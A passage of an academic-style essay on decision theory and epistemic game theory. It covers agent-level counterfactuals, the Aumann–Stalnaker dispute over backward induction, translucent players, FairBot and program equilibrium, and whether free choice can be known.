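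Alice's problem comes from the counterfactuals themselves, so ignoring some outcomes is not enough to solve it. *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, also by Williamson and Sandgren, offers two remedies for bets on the laws. The first allows impossible worlds, where the past and the laws stay the same but the agent acts differently. The second changes how the problem describes the laws, so that the description always refers to the actual laws. Impossible worlds would let Alice affirm D, but they bring back the question of what else is true in a world that contradicts itself.

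Ahmed argues in *Causal Decision Theory* (2013) that causal decision theory can escape such cases only through a change that entails incompatibilism. Sandgren and Williamson's theory is evidence against this for the bet on the past, because it implies which bet Suzie should take without implying that she couldn't take the other.

### Options at the level of the agent

All these accounts describe the world at the level of fundamental physics. List (2022) argues in *Special-science counterfactuals* that this is the wrong level for most questions about what people could have done. Psychology and economics describe people and their choices without mentioning every particle, so many physical states can correspond to a single state at the level of the agent.

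A small example has four physical states. The laws lead from state 1 to state 3, and from state 2 to state 4:

| Physical state now | Agent-level state now | Next physical state | Next agent-level state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deliberating | 3 | Taking the five |
| 2 | Deliberating | 4 | Taking the ten |

The physical level is deterministic because each state has only one successor. At the agent level, "deliberating" can lead to either bill. List counts an agent-level history as possible if at least one law-abiding physical history corresponds to it, so both continuations are possible.

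To evaluate "if the agent had taken the five", List goes back along the agent-level history to a point where the agent could still have taken the five, and looks at what follows. The agent-level past stays the same and no agent-level law is broken. The conditional isn't vacuous, because there is a possible history in which the agent takes the five. At the agent level, this avoids the choice between a miracle and a changed past.

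The obvious objection is that the agent is in only one physical state. If it is in state 2, it will take the ten, and the history in which it takes the five starts from state 1. Under determinism, states 1 and 2 also have different physical pasts. Physically, then, List's fork involves a changed past like Dorr's, with a difference too small to show up in the agent-level description, so the fork seems to reflect only our ignorance of the physical details.

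List replies that we can't ask whether the world is deterministic without specifying a level. If our best theories of human behavior describe people as having several possible futures, we should take this as seriously as we take the physics of particles. It would be inconsistent to treat chance in physics as real but attribute openness in psychology to our ignorance. Someone who thinks the physical facts settle everything else will probably not be persuaded, because on that view a complete physical description leaves nothing open at any level.

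Even if we accept List's view of levels, a coarser description may still allow only one outcome. If every physical state that counts as "deliberating" leads to the ten, the agent level is deterministic too. This is likely for a reliable computer. If the agent-level description includes the program "return 10" and the fact that the hardware is working, every matching physical state leads to the ten. List's account works better for people, because psychological descriptions of them leave out much of what determines their choices.

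List's approach is also hard to apply to Suzie's bet. List evaluates a conditional at the level of the language that expresses it, but the conditional about her bet mixes two levels, because her choice belongs to the agent level and the slip describes the exact physical state of the world long ago.

Under strong determinism, the forks disappear altogether. The laws then allow only one physical history, and only one agent-level history can correspond to it.

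## Games in which players know their own strategies

Strong determinism allows only one history, so there are no others to compare it with. Game theorists deliberately use models that come close to this. In their standard models, each player knows what they will do, so they make the same choice in every possibility they take seriously. Yet game theorists use these models to judge whether that choice is rational, which requires comparing it with alternatives.

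In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), a model of this kind has three parts:

- A set of states, each of which specifies a strategy for every player.
- For each player, a division of the states into information cells. The player cannot tell the states in a cell apart.
- The probabilities that each player gives to the states in each cell.

The standard models also require all the states in a player's cell to contain the same strategy for that player.

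Here is a simplified version of the entry's example. Ann chooses up or down and Bob chooses left or right, without seeing each other's choice. Ann's payoff comes first:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Down | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The model has four states:

| State | Ann | Bob | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up | Left | 1/8 |
| 2 | Up | Right | 1/8 |
| 3 | Down | Left | 1/8 |
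| 4 | Down | Right | 5/8 |

Ann's cells are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and Bob's are {1, 3} and {2, 4}. In state 1, Ann knows that she plays up, and she considers states 1 and 2 equally likely. "Ann plays down" is false in both states, so it contradicts what she knows, much as "agent() = 5" contradicts a theory that includes the agent's code.

To test whether Ann is rational, we calculate a value for each of her strategies:

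```
value(s) = sum over Bob's strategies t of  P(t) * payoff(s, t)
```

P(t) is the probability that Ann actually gives to Bob's strategy t. In state 1, the values are:

- Up: 1/2 × 3 + 1/2 × 0 = 1.5
- Down: 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1 = 0.5

Ann is rational because up has the higher value. The calculation for down combines her beliefs about Bob with the payoff table, which covers every pair of strategies. It doesn't use any state in which she plays down. The table serves the same purpose as the function result() in the chess program, so no contradiction arises.

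In states 3 and 4, Ann gives left a probability of 1/6. Down is then worth 5/6 and up is worth 1/2, so she is rational there too. The same calculations apply to Bob. Both players are therefore rational in all four states, including states 2 and 3, where they fail to coordinate and get nothing.

### What the formula holds fixed

The formula assumes that Bob's strategy would be the same whatever Ann did. In state 1, this makes down worth 0.5. If we used Ann's beliefs in the states where she plays down, down would be worth 5/6.

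Bonanno points out in *Counterfactuals and the Prisoner's Dilemma* that the basic model doesn't specify what would happen if a player chose differently, so we have to add the assumption of independence. The usual reason for it is that the players choose separately, so neither can influence the other. But their choices can still depend on each other without such influence, as the prisoner's dilemma against a copy showed.

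Bonanno discusses models that make the assumption explicit with a function that picks out the closest states in which a player chooses something else. Suppose a model of the prisoner's dilemma has two states, one where both players cooperate and one where both defect. Player 1 is in the first state and knows it. If the closest state where she defects is the second, she believes that she gets 2 by cooperating and would get 1 by defecting, so cooperating is her best choice given her beliefs.

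The player's beliefs are logically coherent, so anyone who calls her irrational needs a further principle to criticize those beliefs. One possible principle is that when a player supposes that she chooses differently, she must still consider exactly the same strategies possible for the other player.

Even with this principle, imagining that a player chooses differently requires changing something else about her. Suppose that in state 1 Ann played down with the same beliefs about Bob. Down is the worse choice given those beliefs, so she would be irrational. To keep her rational, we would have to change her beliefs. Bonanno makes this point about a similar game, and it resembles Taylor's question about what to make of a maximizing agent that takes the worse bill. The question does not arise with the payoff formula because the formula never describes a state in which Ann has those beliefs and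 plays down.

### The move that Bob never makes

We can't avoid describing such states when players move in turn, because a later player sees what an earlier one did. In a centipede game, two players take turns either to stop the game or to continue. Pacuit and Roy (2012), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, a set of lecture slides, use a version with three moves:

| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
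|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at her first move | 2 | 1 |
| Bob stops | 1 | 6 |
| Ann stops at her second move | 7 | 5 |
| Nobody stops | 6 | 6 |

*Backward induction* solves the game by starting from the last move. At her second move, Ann would stop and get 7 instead of 6. Bob expects this, so he would stop and get 6 instead of 5. Ann expects that, so she stops immediately and gets 2 instead of 1. Both players would have been better off if nobody had stopped.

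Ann's decision depends on what Bob would do at a move he never gets to make. The argument requires that Bob knows Ann is rational. Ann must also know that Bob is rational and that he knows she is. But if Bob knows that Ann knows all this, he can work out that she will stop immediately. So if she continues, something he thought he knew must be false.

*Backwards induction in the centipede game* (1999) suggests that Bob might then doubt that Ann is rational, that she believes he is rational, or that some more complicated belief about beliefs is correct. If he concludes that Ann always continues, he gets 6 whether he stops or continues, so he may as well continue. If Ann expects this, she should continue at her first move and collect 7 at her second.

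### Aumann and Stalnaker

A fact is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Aumann's *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) proved that common knowledge of rationality leads to the backward induction outcome. Aumann stated this theorem at a conference in 1998, and Robert Stalnaker then stated a theorem that common knowledge of rationality does not lead to that outcome. Halpern's *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction* explains how both theorems can be correct.

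Both theorems concern *substantive* rationality. A player is substantively rational if, at every point where they could move, they would be rational if they reached that point. Halpern traces the disagreement to two readings of this counterfactual. His example has the same sequence of moves as the centipede game, but different payoffs:

| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at her first move | 2 | 2 |
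| Bob stops | 1 | 1 |
| Ann stops at her second move | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody stops | 3 | 3 |

Backward induction now tells everyone to continue. The model has five states, which specify what each player would do even at moves that don't happen:

| State | Ann's first move | Bob's move | Ann's second move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stop | Stop | Continue |
| 2 | Continue | Stop | Continue |
| 3 | Continue | Stop | Stop |
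| 4 | Continue | Continue | Continue |
| 5 | Continue | Continue | Stop |

Ann always knows which state she is in. Bob does too, except that he can't tell states 2 and 3 apart. In this model, a player is rational at a move unless they know that some other strategy would give them a higher payoff from that move on.

Suppose the actual state is 1, so Ann stops immediately and both players get 2. Ann's first move is rational, since she knows that Bob would stop and leave her with 1. Her planned second move is rational too, because continuing would pay 3 and stopping would pay nothing. The two readings disagree about Bob's plan to stop:

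- Aumann judges the plan by what Bob knows in state 1. He knows that Ann would continue at her second move, so continuing would pay him 3 instead of 1. His plan is irrational.
- Stalnaker judges it by what Bob would know if Ann had continued. The closest state where this happens, and where all later moves stay the same, is state 2. There Bob can't rule out state 3, in which continuing would get him nothing. His plan is rational.

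On Stalnaker's reading, both players are therefore rational at every move. They both know that the state is 1, so their rationality is common knowledge, yet they each get 2 instead of 3. On the other reading, state 1 is not a counterexample because Bob is not rational there.

Halpern adds a condition under which Stalnaker's reading also leads to backward induction. Bob must already consider possible any continuation of the game that he would consider possible after a surprising move. State 2 violates this condition because there Bob thinks Ann might stop at her second move, which he ruled out in state 1.

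Whether the condition is reasonable depends on what Bob should infer from an unexpected move. The condition lets him treat each move as the start of a new game, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this becomes less plausible when players keep making unexpected moves. In the example, Ann loses 1 by continuing if Bob is going to stop, so seeing her continue gives him some reason to doubt her next move too. Stalnaker's reading therefore seems more natural for describing Bob's reasoning after he sees Ann continue. The other reading describes what the players know about each other's plans before the game starts.

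### Players who may give themselves away

In Stalnaker's model, a surprising move can change what Bob believes. Halpern and Pass (2013), in *Game Theory with Translucent Players*, go further and let one player's change of strategy alter the other's strategy, even when both choose at the same time. Each player still knows their own strategy, but the formula no longer holds the other player's strategy fixed:

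```
value(s) = sum over states w of
           P(w) * payoff(s, other player's strategy in closest(w, s))
```

Here closest(w, s) is the state that would result from w if the player switched to s.

Their example involves two firms, each of which can cooperate with the other or sue it. Suing brings a small reward *r*, and being sued costs a larger amount *p*. Each firm thinks that there is a probability ε that its decision will leak from the boardroom. If a decision to sue leaks, the other firm will sue as well. If the other firm otherwise cooperates, the values are:

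- Cooperate: 0
- Sue: *r* − ε*p*

Cooperating is rational when ε*p* exceeds *r*. Suppose suing brings *r* = 1 and being sued costs *p* = 20. If the chance of a leak, ε, is 10%, suing is worth 1 − 2 = −1, so the firm cooperates. If it is 2%, suing is worth 1 − 0.4 = 0.6, so the firm sues. At 5%, the firm is indifferent.

In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, each player gets 2 if both cooperate. A player who defects gets 3 if the other player doesn't notice and 1 if they do. If the other player notices with probability ε, defecting is worth 3(1 − ε) + ε = 3 − 2ε, so cooperating is better only if ε is more than one half.

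Individuals can also leak their intentions. Halpern and Pass mention that a person's pupils may widen when they are being deceptive, and suggest reading a state as a description of what each player *intends* to do. The closest state where a cautious player acts recklessly may then be one where they are in a reckless frame of mind. This makes it easier to understand how a change in one player's choice could affect anyone else, but the imagined player then differs from the actual one in frame of mind as well as choice.

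The theory also doesn't require players to believe that they would still be rational if they switched strategies, only that the others would be. This is sensible, because a player who knows that a strategy is bad has no reason to think that playing it would be rational.

If players can have any beliefs about how others would respond, few strategies are irrational. We can rule out a strategy only if its best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff of some alternative. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating yields at most 2 and defecting yields at least 1, so this test doesn't rule out cooperating.

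The test is stronger in some other games. Suppose two players each announce a whole number from 1 to 10. Both receive the lower number, and whoever announced the higher one gets an extra 0.5. Announcing 1 gives a player exactly 1, and announcing any other number gives at least 1.5, so we can rule out 1. Once 1 is ruled out, announcing 2 gives exactly 2 and announcing anything higher gives at least 2.5, so we can rule out 2 as well. Repeating this argument rules out every number except 10.

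### Programs that read each other's code

In the setting that Moshe Tennenholtz studied in 2004, each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's source code before it acts. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) explains that a *program equilibrium* is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs, so neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

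The simplest cooperative example in that paper is IsMeBot, which cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Two copies cooperate and get 2 each. Anyone who submits a different program faces a defector and gets at most 1. But if one player adds a harmless comment to the code, the programs no longer match, and both defect.

An agent can avoid this by looking for a proof about what its opponent does. In the notation used earlier, the program FairBot is:

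```
def fairbot(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent(fairbot) = cooperate": return cooperate
    return defect
```

It might seem that two copies would each wait for the other to cooperate first. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) gives the argument that they cooperate:

1. Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".
2. If PA proves P, FairBot's condition is met and it cooperates. So PA proves □P → P.
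3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P, and both copies cooperate.

Both agents reach the better outcome here through a self-fulfilling proof, the same kind of proof that led an agent to take $5 instead of $10 in the five-and-ten problem.

The argument also works for two versions of FairBot with different code. Let P be "both programs cooperate". If PA proves P, it proves that each program cooperates, so each finds a proof that the other cooperates and therefore cooperates itself. PA can again prove this implication, □P → P, so by Löb's theorem it proves P. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) develops this approach to program equilibrium using provability logic.

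If PA is sound, no program can exploit FairBot. FairBot cooperates only when its opponent does, so the opponent gets 2 if FairBot cooperates and at most 1 if FairBot defects, never the 3 that comes from defecting against a cooperator. However, FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, and so gets 2 where defecting would have gotten it 3.

FairBot as written needs an oracle to determine whether a proof exists. The 2016 paper on bounded agents proves a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length and uses it to show that programs with limited resources can cooperate in a similar way.

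Once both players have submitted FairBot, the game is a constant program, and PA refutes "FairBot defects against FairBot". This causes no difficulty because FairBot doesn't rank its actions. The players do the ranking, and they can choose from many programs.

Program equilibrium doesn't determine which program a player should choose, since two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. More generally, Halpern and Pass report that program equilibria can sustain every outcome in which each player gets at least what they could guarantee for themselves. They also note that the approach assumes all players know one another's programs, whereas a translucent player only needs beliefs about how others would respond.

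### Can free choice be known?

*Can Free Choice Be Known?* (Gilboa, 1993) questions the assumption that players know their own choices. Gilboa starts from the argument that identical rational players should cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. He writes that, whatever we think of that argument, it points to a possible inconsistency in the usual way of formalizing knowledge and decision. He recommends that definitions of choice and rationality not assume knowledge of one's own choice.

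In the two-state model of the prisoner's dilemma, Ann and Bob are identical, so they either both cooperate or both defect. If Ann knows her own choice, she also knows Bob's. The standard formula then compares her payoff with what she would get if she changed her choice and Bob kept his, but the model has no state in which their choices differ. Ann can't compare the model's two states either, because she already knows which one she is in.

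One answer is that the model describes players after they have decided. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most work in the field concerns the point at which players have made their choices but don't yet know what the others have done. Bonanno similarly takes "chooses" to mean that the player has irrevocably made up their mind. Knowing one's own choice is then harmless, because deliberation is over. But a test of finished decisions may give little help to someone still deliberating. In the first example, Ann passes the test whether she has chosen up or down.

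Another answer is to weaken the definition of free choice. Fourny (2017) calls the usual assumption, that agents decide independently of each other, a strong definition. He adopts a weaker one, under which an agent is free if it could have acted otherwise, even if others can predict what it does. This allows predictions to vary with choices, but "could have acted otherwise" still needs an explanation.

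Bonanno's *Rational play in games* follows the spirit of Gilboa's advice more closely. A state records only the moves that players actually make, instead of a complete strategy for each player. The model specifies a player's beliefs just before they choose, and only at points that the play reaches. These restrictions remove the need for counterfactuals.

We can see what this changes by returning to the first example and supposing that Ann hasn't yet chosen. She considers all four states possible, so both of her options are consistent with what she knows. But she still has to decide which probabilities to use for Bob's choice:

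| How Ann estimates Bob's choice | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|
| She looks only at the states containing the option she is evaluating | 1.5 | 5/6 |
| She uses the overall probability of left, 1/4, for both options | 3/4 | 3/4 |

The first method treats Ann's choice as evidence about Bob's and recommends that she choose up. The second treats the two choices as independent and leaves her indifferent. Levi would object to either calculation if it required Ann to assign probabilities to her own options. Someone who allows those probabilities must still decide whether Ann should treat her choice as evidence about Bob's.
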